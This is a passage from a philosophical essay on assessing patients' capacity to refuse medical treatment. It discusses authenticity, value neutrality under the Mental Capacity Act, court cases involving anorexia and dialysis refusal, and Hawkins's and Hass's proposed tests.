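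Charland's point about certainty is also weaker than it looks. A Jehovah's Witness is almost certain to refuse a blood transfusion, but few people would call the refusal meaningless. It matters more whether Ruth would respond to a good reason to decline. If she would turn the trial down on learning that it might cost her custody of her daughter, her consent is a choice, even if it is easy to predict. But Charland's worry is justified if nothing could make her turn down free heroin.

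Courts seem to treat addiction and anorexia differently. Gough cites research suggesting that judges tend to assume that people with alcohol use disorder have capacity. Gough also cites Boyle's claim that there is no recorded legal case in which a person with anorexia who refused treatment had capacity. Gough blames the difference on unclear criteria, which leave judges and clinicians to rely on their own views of each disorder.

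### Kim's two questions

In 2016, Scott Kim, a psychiatrist and bioethicist, tried to make authenticity usable by assessors. He proposed adding an "ability to value" to the four abilities, meaning the ability to apply one's own authentic values to a decision. The name can mislead, since people who value nothing were not his main concern.

In Kim's approach, the assessor first asks whether the values behind the decision are really the patient's own or are out of character. If they seem out of character, the assessor asks whether they arose with a mental disorder or after some event connected with an illness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a depressed person who stopped taking medication three weeks ago and began wanting to die soon afterwards. This wish is out of character, and its onset is linked to the person's illness.

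Kim's second question distinguishes changes in values caused by illness from other changes, much as a test of appreciation distinguishes patients who reject a diagnosis because of psychosis from those who reject it on religious grounds. A man who becomes devout at 50 may be acting out of character, but his new values do not count against him if no illness explains the change.

Kim's proposal depends on estimating what the patient would want without the illness. Hass (2022), in *The values and rules of capacity assessments*, illustrates this with a severely depressed patient who refuses treatment for early cancer. The assessor may presume that this patient would not prefer death if they were not depressed, in which case the judgement that produced the refusal is, in Kim's phrase, like "an enemy within".

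Kim warned assessors to use the test very carefully. According to the encyclopedia entry, he did not think that an impaired ability to value was enough by itself to show incapacity, and he was vague about how much it should count. Hass reads him as making a stronger claim, that sufficiently severe inauthenticity amounts to incapacity. A clinician needs to know whether two yes answers establish incapacity or are only a reason to assess further.

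Hawkins objected in the same year that Kim's caution leaves many of the hardest cases unresolved, as her two patients illustrate. Terence has had anorexia for only two years, so his doctors may be able to show that he used to care about other things and that the change came with the illness. On the cautious reading, they still could not find him incapable on that basis alone. Donna came willingly for surgery, so her refusal of antibiotics is out of character, but it followed her husband's news rather than the onset of a disorder. The assessor would probably have to answer no to Kim's second question and let her refuse.

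Kim could accept this result. He was trying to avoid mistaking a real change of values for a symptom, and a test broad enough to flag Donna might also flag people who had reconsidered their values. But he would then have to give up the claim that authenticity explains what is wrong in the cases that started the dispute.

### Patients who identify with their illness

Many people with anorexia talk about it as something separate from themselves. Hermann and colleagues report that Hope's group found patients who distinguished a real self from an anorexic one, and others who saw anorexia as part of a single self. If assessors let each patient decide which values are hers, they could set aside the anorexic values of the first group but not those of the second. Refusals of treatment would then be hardest to override in the patients whom the illness had changed most.

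Assessors could avoid this by no longer treating the patient as the final authority on who she is. According to the encyclopedia entry, anyone who wants to explain these patients' incapacity in terms of authenticity will probably have to do so. That is a large concession, because authenticity was appealing as a way to judge a patient by her own values rather than her doctor's.

Gough argues that the usual accounts of authenticity fail here for a common reason. Suppose a 14-year-old girl with no disorder freely decides to lose some weight. The desire grows until she organises the rest of her life around it. She gives up every wish that conflicts with it, eventually including her wish to live. By then her desires fit together perfectly, and she endorses the wish to be thin even after reflecting on where it came from. Gough calls this "tyrannical coherence", because one desire has produced the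 harmony by displacing all those that conflicted with it.

He proposes a further condition, that a person decides autonomously only if she can resist the influence of any given feeling or desire on the decision. An assessor can apply this condition without judging whether thinness is worth wanting or knowing what the girl was like at 13. The condition also fits Ruth's case, since people commonly fear that an addicted person cannot resist her craving.

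However, the condition may be too strict. A father who could not bring himself to leave his dying child is also unable to resist a feeling, but few people would deny that he decided to stay. The condition is also hard to apply, because a patient who never resists her wish to be thin may be unable to resist it or may not want to. Gough also assumes that patients with tyrannical coherence lack capacity. Someone who agrees with Whiting that the anorexic and the jockey have the same abilities would want an argument for that.

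### No earlier self to compare

Kim's first question assumes that the patient once had different values, but anorexia often begins too early for that. If a woman has been ill since she was 12, her doctors can compare her present values only with those she had as a child. Hermann and colleagues note that even a healthy child of ten is only starting to form an idea of what is worth wanting.

Lifelong depression raises the same difficulty. Hass's patient with cancer has been severely depressed all his life and regards the depression as essential to who he is. He wants the cancer to free him from it. An assessor who looks for inconsistency will find none, because the patient's despair about treatment matches his despair about everything else. He would pass the assessment even if his depression were treatable and his cancer curable.

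Kim could instead ask what this man would want if he were not depressed, but nobody has ever met him when he wasn't. The assessor will probably guess that he would want to live. That guess may well be right, but it is based only on what most people want. An assessor who relies on it is judging him by the average person's values, which value neutrality was supposed to prevent.

If the patient's cancer can wait, doctors can offer to treat his depression first, as Rudnick proposes. They could then ask him what he wants once he has recovered, instead of guessing what he would want if he were healthy. But he might refuse treatment for depression too, and for the same reason.

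### What illness can teach

People also change their values for good reasons, which often arise from illness. Suppose a woman agreed to dialysis because she had always fought for every year of life. After three years she has had enough and wants to stop. The change is out of character and began with her illness, so a careless assessor could answer yes to both of Kim's questions, even though the woman now knows far more about dialysis than when she accepted it.

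The encyclopedia entry distinguishes decisions that an illness causes from decisions that reflect what a person has learned by being ill. This distinction is sound but may be very hard for an outsider to apply. Asking the patient what she has learned is a good start. The woman on dialysis can describe the tiredness after each session and the days she loses, and can say whether a gentler schedule would change her mind. The person who stopped taking antidepressants three weeks ago may be able to say only that everything has become pointless. If the wish to die also fades when the medication takes effect again, there is much stronger reason to attribute it to the depression.

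Hass thinks that Kim's consistency test would count moments of clarity against patients. He imagines a man who has drunk heavily for decades, keeps being admitted to hospital with seizures, and turns down rehabilitation every time. If the man finally accepted, his decision would be inconsistent with all his earlier choices, so under the test it would count as a sign of incapacity.

This objection works against the stability account, as it did in Ruth's case, but it does not work well against Kim. As Hass himself presents it, Kim's test casts doubt on a decision only if the decision also comes from some pathology. A sudden willingness to accept rehabilitation does not come from alcoholism, so Kim has no reason to doubt it. The objection is more serious when the near-death experience leads a patient to refuse something, because an assessor who disapproves of the refusal can easily put it down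 to the illness.

Hass also argues that the test adds little. If a long talk about her values leads a depressed patient to see that she wants treatment after all, the talk helped her, not the test, and her doctors should have had that talk anyway. That is true, but busy doctors are more likely to have it if the criteria require them to ask about values.

### Valuing as an ability

Kim has since moved away from authenticity. *The ability to value* (2024), which he wrote with Lauren Harcarik and Joseph Millum, focuses on whether a patient can use the values she has rather than on whether those values are really hers. To value something, in their sense, is to think that it matters regardless of whether one wants it. Ruth craves heroin, but she does not think it matters in the way that her daughter matters.

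The ability has four parts, and illness can damage any of them:

- A person must *have* some relevant values. A severely depressed man may not care at all whether he lives or dies, and refuse treatment only because doing nothing is easier.
- She must have *access* to them. Terror of a needle can make a woman lose sight of how much she wants the treatment.
- She must be able to *reason* with them about what to do. One patient with schizophrenia agreed to a pacemaker whenever a reassuring senior cardiologist spoke to him, and refused it whenever a junior colleague came to take him to the operating room.
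- She must be able to *act* on the result. Someone with an addiction may conclude that she should not use drugs and then use them on impulse.

Kim, Harcarik and Millum add two conditions. The damage must be substantial, since everyone sometimes acts against their better judgement, and most people with addictions who do so are still competent. It must also come from some dysfunction of the mind or brain, diagnosed or not. They fear that without the second condition, clinicians would treat unusual values as a sign of damage.

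The proposal works well for patients who reason soundly from unusual values. Some people feel that a healthy limb is not part of them and want it amputated. If such a person compares life with and without the limb, and chooses amputation to end his distress, he has used his values successfully. An assessor who asked only whether the desire came from a disorder would probably find him incapable.

It works less well for action. The paper quotes a patient with anorexia who longed to eat a bowl of melon her mother had brought, but her hands shook and she could not do it. She was plainly unable to eat, but a capacity test for treatment usually concerns whether the patient can permit something that other people will carry out. She might be unable to lift the melon to her mouth and still be able to agree to a feeding tube. Her inability to eat matters for consent only if the same fear also prevents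 her from agreeing to the tube.

The new version also no longer covers the hardest cases. A woman who has calmly put thinness first for ten years has values, knows what they are, reasons from them and acts on them. Terence probably does too. Both would pass unless an assessor found some hidden conflict. Many patients with anorexia report conflict, but not all do. By dropping the question of whether the values are authentic, Kim and his colleagues avoid most of its difficulties but lose their only explanation for why such a patient might lack capacity.

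### People who still value but cannot weigh their options

All these proposals add a requirement to the four abilities. But dementia can impair a person's reasoning more than her values. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease can still value things, even though they forget and confuse too many facts to make their own treatment decisions. A retired teacher may not know what her tablets are for, but still think it matters to be patient with children and feel ashamed when she snaps at one.

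Jaworska accepted that such people lack capacity, but denied that their doctors should therefore turn straight to an advance directive, a document written earlier to govern their care after they lost capacity. She thought their current values mattered more, and that other people should, within reason, help them pursue goals they can no longer pursue alone.

Jongsma and colleagues doubt that people with dementia can value in the required way. According to *The problem of value change*, they distinguish preferences, which rest on values developed over time, from wishes, which come and go. They think people with dementia have wishes but probably not new values. *The problem of value change* replies that this depends on a demanding definition of valuing, since a person might value something without having reflected on that value and revised it over the years. Doctors could gather some evidence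 by asking the teacher again. If she gives the same answer next week, having forgotten that anyone asked, she is expressing something more lasting than a passing wish.

In *Three Kinds of Decision-Making Capacity for Refusing Medical Interventions*, Navin, Brummett and Wasserman (2021) go further than Jaworska and argue that some of these patients have capacity to refuse. They discuss Mrs P, who is 77 and has dementia and kidney disease. She arrived in hospital after five days of refusing food and medicine and saying she wanted to die. With regular dialysis and feeding, she would probably live to leave hospital. She says she wants no more procedures or tubes and just wants to go home. She cannot explain why she has a catheter in her chest, so her doctors judge that she lacks capacity and her daughter consents for her. Staff have to sedate and restrain her for dialysis, and she pulls out her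 feeding tube.

The standard model would require Mrs P to understand and compare all her options. Navin and colleagues think two simpler kinds of refusal deserve the same respect. In a burdens-based refusal, the patient objects so strongly to something in every available treatment that no likely benefit could make up for it. In a goals-based refusal, she has an overriding goal, such as going home or letting the disease take its course, that treatment would prevent. Similarly, someone who hates the thought of moving house can turn down every flat in the city without viewing any.

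Her doctors would still have to check that she has given the same reason each time and understands in a general way how serious the consequences could be. They would also have to check that nobody has pressured her and that her refusal does not result from a delusion or a mental illness.

The argument is persuasive for a patient who has always refused tubes and knows that she may die without one. It is less certain for Mrs P, because judging that no benefit could outweigh a tube requires a comparison, and she may be unable to keep the benefit in mind long enough to make it. People with dementia also sometimes ask to go home when they are at home, so her request may express fear or discomfort rather than a goal. If she stopped pulling at the tube once staff relieved the discomfort, her objection was not overriding.

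If Jaworska is right, Mrs P's daughter still decides, but she should give great weight to what her mother now cares about. If Navin and colleagues are right and Mrs P passes the checks, Mrs P decides for herself. Their proposal is unusual in this dispute because it could return authority to patients by giving them two more ways to qualify. Charland and Kim instead add a requirement that every patient must meet.

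### What ordinary people think

Many people outside medicine seem to share the view that values matter more than reasoning. *The True Self and Decision-Making Capacity* (Toomey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which American participants read a short story about a person with substantial cognitive decline, who would lack capacity on most traditional accounts. The person asked for a medical treatment in some versions and refused it in others. Most participants thought doctors should do what the person wanted. Those who thought the person was still his or her true self were more likely to hold this view.

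Toomey and colleagues conclude that, for their participants, a decision's agreement with the true self seemed necessary and sufficient for respecting it. They also suggest that the true self may explain Hawkins's verdicts on Terence and Donna, who seem to be choosing against theirs. A single principle could then cover patients above and below the usual cognitive threshold, without a separate theory of when cognition matters.

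The evidence they describe does not support so strong a claim. The correlation could arise because people first decide that the patient deserves respect and then describe her as still herself. The story was also about a person whose reasoning had declined, so it did not test how participants would judge someone like Terence, who reasons well and wants something that alarms everyone. The title of the underlying study, *Advance medical decision-making differs across first- and third-person perspectives*, suggests that people answer differently when they imagine themselves as the patient. If so, their answers depend on more than facts about her.

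Judgements about the true self also depend on the values of the person judging. In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found that people were more likely to see someone's true self in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad. Participants with different moral values therefore disagreed about the same person's true self. An assessor who thinks nobody could really want to die for thinness may conclude that Terence's true self wants to live, even though her only evidence is her own disapproval of his choice.

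Surveys can show what people hope capacity law will protect, and lawmakers have reason to listen if most citizens think a confused old woman's steady refusal deserves more respect than it gets. But surveys cannot show that a patient has a true self or that an assessor can detect it. Majority opinion is also a poor guide to which refusals are authentic, because the right to refuse matters most to patients whose values the majority finds hard to believe.

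## Whether values can be kept out of the assessment

Several philosophers think an assessor can't leave values out of the assessment, even if she applies only the legal criteria for fear of imposing her own values on the patient. They think applying the criteria already involves judging what ought to matter to the patient.

### What it takes to "use or weigh" information

Their main example is the Mental Capacity Act, under which a person lacks capacity if a disturbance of the mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, "use or weigh" it in deciding, or communicate her decision. Weighing is the hardest of these to check, because a patient may describe her risk of death accurately, discuss it at length, and then decide as though it did not exist.

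Banner (2012), in *Unreasonable reasons*, imagines a man at traffic lights who is warned that a lorry is speeding down the road and ignoring the red lights. He understands the warning but steps out in front of the lorry. An onlooker who knows nothing about his reasoning would still say that he had failed to use the information, because a person who wanted to live ought not to have stepped out. Banner thinks that assessors reason the same way, and that when they say a patient cannot weigh a risk, they mean that the risk has not affected her decision as it should have.

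Banner thinks there only has to be a reasonable connection between what the patient hears, what she believes and values, and what she decides, and that she does not have to choose what her doctor would choose. The connection can fail because of her beliefs, her values or her emotions.

Values are easiest to keep out of the assessment when the problem lies in a patient's beliefs. In one English case, a woman refused an emergency caesarean because she denied that she was pregnant. In another, a woman refused a hysterectomy because she wanted children and believed she had none, although she had two grown-up children. The judges could identify the problem without evaluating what either woman wanted. But Banner warns against a simple rule that patients must believe the facts. A man with schizophrenia who needed an amputation for gangrene believed he was a world-famous doctor, but a court upheld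 his refusal because this delusion did not affect his decision.

A Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood and a patient with anorexia who refuses food may both describe the danger correctly and give it little weight. Both can weigh the danger if that only means mentioning it and comparing it with other things, but neither can if it means giving death as much weight as most people do. An assessor who finds only the patient with anorexia incapable therefore seems to be judging that a religious reason for risking death is more acceptable than hers. Banner doubts that any clear standard separates values that undermine capacity from unusual but legitimate ones such as religious commitments, and cites the philosopher Jules Holroyd's chapter on values and reasons, *Clarifying Capacity* (2012).

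The assessor could instead ask only whether the decision follows from the patient's own values. That has not always satisfied judges. In 1995 the Court of Appeal considered the case of a depressed woman who was refusing to eat and explained her reasons clearly and rigorously. One judge said her acute self-analysis made him doubt that she had made "a true choice".

### Two refusals in the Court of Protection

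E was 32 and had studied to be a doctor. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *A Local Authority v E & Others* (2012), she had severe anorexia, a personality disorder, and dependence on alcohol and prescribed opiates. She had eaten no solid food for more than a year and taken no calories for two months. Doctors had detained her about ten times in six years, and she had twice tried to make an advance decision. Her parents and the care team thought treatment could do no more for her and that she should die in comfort.

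The judge, Peter Jackson, found that E lacked capacity and should be fed against her wishes. In The Independent's *Judge rules that anorexic woman should be fed against will*, he describes her compulsion to avoid calories as "the card that trumps all others". He added that the need not to gain weight overpowered every other thought. This sounds like a finding about E's abilities. If one thought overpowers all the others, she cannot compare them, and that is true whatever anyone thinks of thinness.

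Another judge came closer to evaluating a patient's reasons. Beatrice, who also had anorexia, understood that she might die. Hill Dickinson's *Anorexia nervosa and capacity* quotes Mr Justice Mostyn as saying that "there is nothing to put on the scales objectively in favour of starvation". Beatrice herself might have counted relief from the terror of gaining weight in its favour. By adding "objectively", the judge excluded that reason, which he could do only by deciding for himself which considerations count. He may well have been right about Beatrice, but his reasoning illustrates Banner's point that a judge who finds a patient unable to weigh information may be relying on a view about how much weight the information deserved.

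In 2015 the same court let a woman known as C refuse dialysis. She had damaged her kidneys in a suicide attempt the year after doctors diagnosed her with breast cancer. Dialysis would probably save her life, but the chance that she would need it permanently was growing. Morr & Co's *Kings College NHS Foundation Trust v C and Anor* quotes Mr Justice MacDonald, who described her as living "entirely, and unapologetically on her own terms" and as prizing youth, beauty and a life that "sparkles". Her hospital argued that the refusal itself showed that she was unable to decide.

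The judge did not accept this. In a passage quoted by the UK Human Rights Blog (2015), he said that a person may be able to weigh a piece of information and choose to give it no weight, and that applying her own values in this way does not make her incapable. He still found the case "difficult and finely balanced", according to Mental Health Law Online's *King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C* (2015), and ruled for C because the hospital had not proved that she lacked capacity.

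Both women gave the prospect of survival very little weight. The judges treated E as unable to give it more and C as unwilling to. That difference is real, but the women's refusals alone do not reveal it. A judge may see choice in C and compulsion in E partly because they find a life of parties and good looks shallow but understandable, and a life of starvation incomprehensible.

### Whether neutrality is impossible

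Hass goes further than Banner and argues that assessors cannot rationally exclude judgements about a patient's values. People set up a procedure to promote something, in this case patients' freedom to live by their own beliefs, and the only reason to include a step is that it serves that aim. Hass concludes that procedural rules cannot ultimately be separated from substantive ones, since even a procedural rule promotes the value that justifies it.

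Hass also thinks that assessors who use the four-abilities model are not neutral about the patient's own values, though a defender of the model could accept the points above and still claim that they are. Instructing assessors to disregard those values is itself a decision about how the values should count, and the patient may die as a result. He also argues that doctors cannot avoid taking a side. If a man with depression refuses treatment for a curable cancer, his doctors must regard the refusal either as a mistake or as no mistake, and both views are value judgements.

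Hass is right that a neutral procedure is not neutral in its purpose or effects, though few defenders would claim that it is. But he does not show that the person applying it must judge what the patient values, and the work of an election official suggests otherwise. People hold elections because they value self-government, and counting the votes can put a terrible candidate in office, but the official does not have to judge the candidate to count a vote. A doctor can likewise honour a refusal that she considers a dreadful mistake, or about which she has no opinion, because the patient has the right to make it.

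Banner's argument is harder to answer because it concerns the assessor's own task. An assessor can't judge whether someone has weighed a risk without some idea of what weighing it would involve, whereas an official can count votes without any theory of good government.

### The defence of neutrality

If assessors' values do affect their verdicts, that may be a reason for stricter rules. It does not show that assessors should be free to use their values. In Ertle's *Assessing medical decision-making capacity* (2025), clinicians judged a described patient, and those who valued autonomy were more likely to find capacity than those who put health and safety first. A patient's right to refuse should not depend on which clinician is on duty. Ertle thinks that assessors should regularly ask about patients' values, and that standardised approaches could help them use the answers more consistently.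 An assessor can follow both recommendations without deciding whether those values are good.

Neutrality also protects people who disagree about how to live. In Banner's examples, a doctor may treat medical expertise as authoritative when her patient does not, put an individual's life first when the patient puts the family first, or underestimate how frightening a treatment is because it is routine for her. None of these differences shows that the patient is thinking badly. If doctors could treat their own ranking of values as correct, patients from minority cultures and religions would probably lose authority over their own treatment most often.

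*Mental capacity—why look for a paradigm shift?* defends an ideal that Justice Bell set out in the Supreme Court of Victoria, Australia. In his view, assessments respect patients most when they are "criteria-focussed, evidence-based, person-centred and non-judgmental". Spelling out what can go wrong in a decision can bring assessments closer to this ideal. *Broad concepts and messy realities* examined 131 court judgments from 2008 to 2018 and sorted the reasons that judges and expert witnesses gave for their views on capacity into nine kinds, including an inability to grasp information intellectually and an inability to imagine things or think abstractly. An assessor who has to name such a failure and give evidence for it is less able to disguise disapproval as a finding about "weighing".

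The most direct answer to Banner is to read "weigh" formally, as MacDonald did. The assessor asks whether the patient *could* give the information weight, and lets her decide how much. One way to test this is to imagine different facts. Suppose C would have accepted dialysis if her doctors could have promised that she would need it for only a month. Then the risk of needing it for life was influencing her decision, and she had weighed it. Suppose E would have refused calories whatever anyone promised her, even if she badly wanted what they promised. Then she probably could not weigh anything against her fear. The assessor reaches both conclusions without judging whether C was right to value a sparkling life, or E a thin body, above survival.

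This removes much of the value judgement, but not all of it. Some Jehovah's Witnesses would also refuse blood whatever anyone promised them. A defender can say that Witnesses are still able to reconsider their faith, and that some do, but some people with anorexia also reconsider thinness. When the formal test does not distinguish the two cases, the assessor may rely on her own sense of which commitments are reasonable.

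The Mental Capacity Act forbids assessors to find someone incapable "merely" because they make an unwise decision. *A Clinician's Brief Guide to the Mental Capacity Act* explains that this arguably allows an assessor to take a decision's consequences into account, provided they are never the only factor. But the article considers it contrary to the Act's ethos to hold patients to a higher standard when a decision would harm them or when they have often decided unwisely.

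### Hawkins's definition of capacity

Hawkins accepts that her proposal breaks the rule of value neutrality as people usually state it. She thinks that the rule is a means of protecting patients, and that in a few cases an assessor can protect them better without it.

Hawkins starts with why we want good reasoning. Buchanan and Brock had pointed out that competence is competence *to do something*, in this case to make a good enough decision. They counted a decision as good if it was coherent and suited the patient's aims. Hawkins replies that these qualities matter because they usually help people get what they want, and that patients normally want medicine to serve their own good. Society tests capacity because it wants to leave people free while protecting those who are worse than others at looking after themselves. She therefore defines capacity as the ability to keep track of one's own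 interests at least as well as most people do.

Patients sometimes have aims other than their own interests. A grandmother may turn down an expensive treatment so that her family can keep the house. Hawkins does not want to stop her, because someone who is able to look after her own interests is also free to sacrifice them. But Hawkins thinks that freedom means little to a person who cannot keep track of her interests.

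This definition sets a low standard because it compares the patient with most people. Ordinary adults misjudge what will make them happy, marry the wrong people and put off seeing the doctor. A patient who judges her own interests at least as well as they judge theirs has capacity under this definition, even when she is about to make a terrible choice.

To apply the definition, Hawkins adds a test for patients who have all four abilities. Such a patient lacks capacity for the decision only if both of the following are true:

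- Good evidence shows that she is about to make a serious prudential mistake.
- She has a condition that is known to make people likelier than usual to make prudential mistakes.

Hawkins considers neither of these acceptable alone. With only the first, doctors could overrule anyone who chose badly. She objects on this ground to Neil Pickering and colleagues' 2022 argument that the harmfulness of a decision can sometimes justify finding a person incapable. With only the second, a diagnosis would be enough to take away a person's authority to decide.

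### How to recognise a serious mistake

An assessor who calls a choice a mistake needs some view of what is good for the patient. Philosophers have never agreed on a theory of welfare, so Hawkins relies on three things that affect welfare on nearly every theory. Happiness, in her sense, is a generally positive emotional outlook on life, not a passing pleasure. Evaluative engagement means being involved with the people and projects that matter deeply to the person. Suffering, physical or emotional, makes a life worse.

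The assessor has to apply all three from the patient's point of view. A life without music might be a disaster for a violinist but no loss to her brother. The assessor also has to look beyond what the patient wants today, since people often pursue something and later find that it has made them unhappy or kept them from something they care about more. Hawkins would ask how the patient is likely to see the decision and its consequences as she lives with them.

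A mistake counts only if it is irreversible and the patient is about to choose something far worse for her than another option she could easily take. Choosing death is a serious mistake if the life she gives up would have contained significantly more good than bad. Choosing an operation with a slightly slower recovery is not, because detecting so small a difference would require a much more exact and disputed theory of welfare.

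Hawkins would entrust these judgements to a psychiatric consultant with special training who knows the patient group, rather than to the patient's relatives or general clinicians. Several people would take part in each assessment and would have to justify their opinions to one another in terms of the three components. The patient would count as capable unless they agreed that she was making a serious mistake.

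The second requirement also needs evidence. Researchers would have to show that people with the condition make serious mistakes more often than others, and Hawkins does not allow them to assume that choosing death is a mistake. For anorexia, she suggests tracking the quality of life of patients who recover fully and of those who do not. If the first group generally live well, a patient with a high chance of full recovery who chooses death is probably giving up a good life.

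A "condition" in her sense could be a diagnosis or a clinically recognisable state without an agreed name. It could also cover only part of a diagnostic group, such as people who have had anorexia for less than a certain number of years. But the people it covers must have more in common than a tendency to choose badly, or the second requirement would add nothing to the first.

### Terence, Donna and a patient with poor prospects

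Terence is the clearest case. Under Hawkins's test, the assessors would consider the life he would probably have as well as his stated preference. After two years of anorexia, he still has a high chance of full recovery with treatment, and if he recovered, he would probably have many years that he himself would value. His refusal therefore looks like a serious mistake, and it is also the kind of choice that the rigid outlook typical of anorexia tends to produce. Hawkins would find him incapable of making this decision.

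Hawkins thinks that Donna is probably making a serious mistake too, because she has recovered from depression before and most people get over the end of a marriage. Her condition is harder to name, because the psychiatrists Hawkins consulted disagreed about whether Donna had any diagnosis, and she has not been low for long enough to count as clinically depressed. Hawkins would place her among people who have just had life-changing news and temporarily cannot think or care about their likely future. If Donna had lifelong depression that no treatment relieved, Hawkins would be less sure that she was making a mistake.

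Hawkins expects a different answer for a woman who has had severe anorexia for 20 years. Such patients have little chance of full recovery, and many report a poor quality of life. Hawkins claims only that refusing treatment would not be clearly bad for this woman, not that it would be good for her. The first requirement is therefore not met, and the woman may refuse.

Hawkins calls her verdicts guesses, which better evidence could overturn. The table also includes Mr Adler, who would rather die of his bowel tumour than live with a stoma.

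| Patient | Serious mistake by the patient's own lights? | Condition that makes such mistakes likelier? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terence | Probably | Yes, recent anorexia | Lacks capacity |
| Donna | Probably | Yes, if assessors can define her state of shock | Lacks capacity |
| Woman with anorexia for 20 years | Unclear | Probably | Has capacity |
| Mr Adler | Perhaps, since many people adapt to a stoma | No | Has capacity |

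A strength of the test is that under it Terence loses the authority to decide, while the woman who has been ill much longer keeps it. The argument from pathological values would probably disqualify both. It would also give no weight to her knowledge of what treatment is like and how little it has done for her.

E's case is a good trial of the test because it falls between these two. She had controlled her eating since she was 11, but *Re E (Medical Treatment: Anorexia)* (2012) puts her chance of full recovery at 20% to 30%, and only if staff fed her through a tube for at least a year, under physical or chemical restraint. One assessor might think a one-in-four chance of a good life was worth a terrible year. Another might reply that Hawkins's test requires a better option that the patient could easily take, and that a year of restraint is not easy. If they could not settle this, E would count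 as capable, provided she had the four abilities. The judge's finding that her fear overpowered every other thought suggests that she might not have had them.

English judges consider a patient's welfare at a different stage, after they have found that she lacks capacity. E's prospects therefore counted when the judge decided what would be best for her. *Anorexia*, a table of court cases by Butler-Cole, Wenban-Smith and Kohn (2024), quotes him as saying that he would not have overruled her if further treatment had been futile. A woman with no prospects might therefore avoid forced feeding under either approach, but in an English court a judge would decide that for her, whereas under Hawkins's test she would decide for herself.

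### Objections to the test

Critics may object that the test is paternalistic. Hawkins answers that overriding a person for her own good is wrong only if she is competent, so these critics are assuming her competence, which is the point in dispute. Her logic is correct, but it won't reassure anyone who fears that doctors will use a wider definition of incapacity to get their way. Her better reply is that the freedom to make mistakes belongs to people whose judgement is about as good as most people's. The second requirement preserves that freedom for them, so Mr Adler keeps his right to refuse even if his refusal is foolish.

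Hawkins gives a similar reply about value neutrality. She thinks the rule of value neutrality exists to prevent doctors and relatives from imposing values that do not serve the patient, and to leave people free to make mistakes. Her test respects the first purpose by judging welfare from the patient's point of view, and the second by applying only to people who have a relevant condition.

This works only if the patient's side is easy to identify, but treatment can change that side. After treatment, Terence might be glad to be alive because he no longer cares so much about thinness. Hawkins counts his later satisfaction as evidence that his refusal was a mistake by his own standards. Terence could answer that he does not hold those standards yet. He might compare himself to a monk whose friends plan to take him from his monastery and make him contented with married life. The monk's later contentment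 would not show that he had been wrong to take his vows. Hawkins would let the monk stay, because he has no condition that impairs his judgement. But then her view depends heavily on the second requirement, since a person's later happiness is not enough to justify overriding him.

*The American Journal of Bioethics* published commentaries with her article. One of them, Emily Largent's *Capacity, Disability, and Hedonic Adaptation* (2024), begins with the real case of Dax Cowart, who suffered burns to 65% of his body in a propane explosion in 1973. He begged a bystander for a gun, and afterwards said repeatedly that he did not want treatment. A psychiatrist found that he had capacity, but members of his care team doubted that anyone could decide after such a trauma, and they continued to treat him. He lost an eye, the sight of the other and parts of his fingers, and he later described his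 time in hospital as "pure hell". He later suffered from depression and attempted suicide, but he also became a lawyer and married several times.

On the day of the explosion, Cowart would probably have met both of Hawkins's requirements. He had just been through a life-changing event, and many people who become disabled adapt better than they expect. But he was still refusing treatment months later, when shock was a much weaker explanation and he knew what treatment involved. Assessors also have to weigh the suffering that treatment caused against the life it made possible. By then, careful assessors could well have disagreed with one another, in which case he would have had the right to stop treatment.

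Cowart's later life makes the case even harder. He came to enjoy living, yet he maintained for decades that his doctors should have let him die. Hawkins tells assessors to consider how the patient will come to see both the decision and its consequences, but Cowart judged the two differently. An assessor who looked only at his later happiness would conclude that he had been about to make a serious mistake, though Cowart would have said that the choice was still his.

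Another worry is that Hawkins's test uses a group's record against an individual. Two patients could be about to make the same mistake for the same reasons, and only the one with a diagnosis would lose the right to make it. Hawkins replies that a diagnosis is never enough under her test and that the patient keeps the right to make other decisions. But a rule can treat people unequally even if a diagnosis is only one of its two conditions. *Process and Rigor in Decision-Making Capacity Evaluations*, a commentary from the perspective of disability ethics, raises the issues of bias, stigma and the "dignity of risk", the idea that disabled people are as entitled as anyone else to take chances with their lives.

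As worded, the test also does not require the condition to have caused the mistake. Suppose that Terence, who has anorexia, were also a lifelong Jehovah's Witness and refused a blood transfusion after a car crash. Assessors might think that he was throwing away a good life. Both requirements would then seem to be met, although his refusal had nothing to do with his anorexia. Hawkins presumably does not want this result, because she intends the condition as evidence that the decision reflects an inability to keep track of one's interests. She could prevent it by requiring the mistake to be of a kind that the condition is known to produce. Terence could then refuse the transfusion but not food.

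Hawkins's definition already supplies a single standard for all patients, because both a failure to understand the facts and a condition like Terence's can prevent people from looking after themselves. Toomey and colleagues suggest the true self as the single standard, but they concede that a prudential mistake may not be the same as a choice against one's true self. An assessor who uses Hawkins's test can ask, without first settling who Terence really is, whether he would have a life he enjoyed.

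### Hass's openly evaluative test

Hass takes the idea of a serious prudential mistake from Hawkins but uses it differently. He thinks value judgements are unavoidable, so he wants assessors to make them openly, so that patients and families can dispute them. He would give priority to preserving life, which he considers arguably the most important ethical commitment of modern medicine. A refusal that will lead to death is then presumably a mistake until someone gives a good reason to think otherwise.

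One of Hass's examples is a man with a lifelong alcohol disorder who is in hospital with severe withdrawal. The man knows he should stay for treatment of his liver but wants to leave so that he can drink. Hass argues that a decision is not autonomous if it comes from symptoms that disable the person's reasoning. Doctors who discharge such a man out of respect for his autonomy assume he has it. They may also end his chance to make any later choices, because he could die without treatment.

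This is persuasive while the withdrawal lasts, and Hawkins's test would probably give the same result, because the man would be making an irreversible mistake and has a condition that plausibly makes such mistakes common. Both tests would probably also count against Hass's other patient, the man with lifelong depression who refuses cancer treatment, because Hass supposes both illnesses are treatable.

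Hawkins's and Hass's approaches lead to different results when it is unclear whether the patient would be better off alive. For the woman with 20 years of anorexia, Hawkins's assessors would fail to agree and would leave the decision to her. Hass's assessors would presume that she should live, and she or someone on her behalf would have to overcome that presumption. Hass acknowledges that one could reasonably put the relief of suffering above the preservation of life, but he does not pursue the question, although this woman's case depends on it.

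Hass's argument that some values must enter the assessment also does not support the ones he chooses. The medical profession is committed to preserving life, and patients gained the right to refuse treatment because they do not always share that commitment. Being open about the presumption is better than hiding it, since a patient can at least argue against a value her assessor admits to. But she would still be arguing as a hospital patient with the people who decide whether she may leave.

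## Whether emotion and values can be measured fairly

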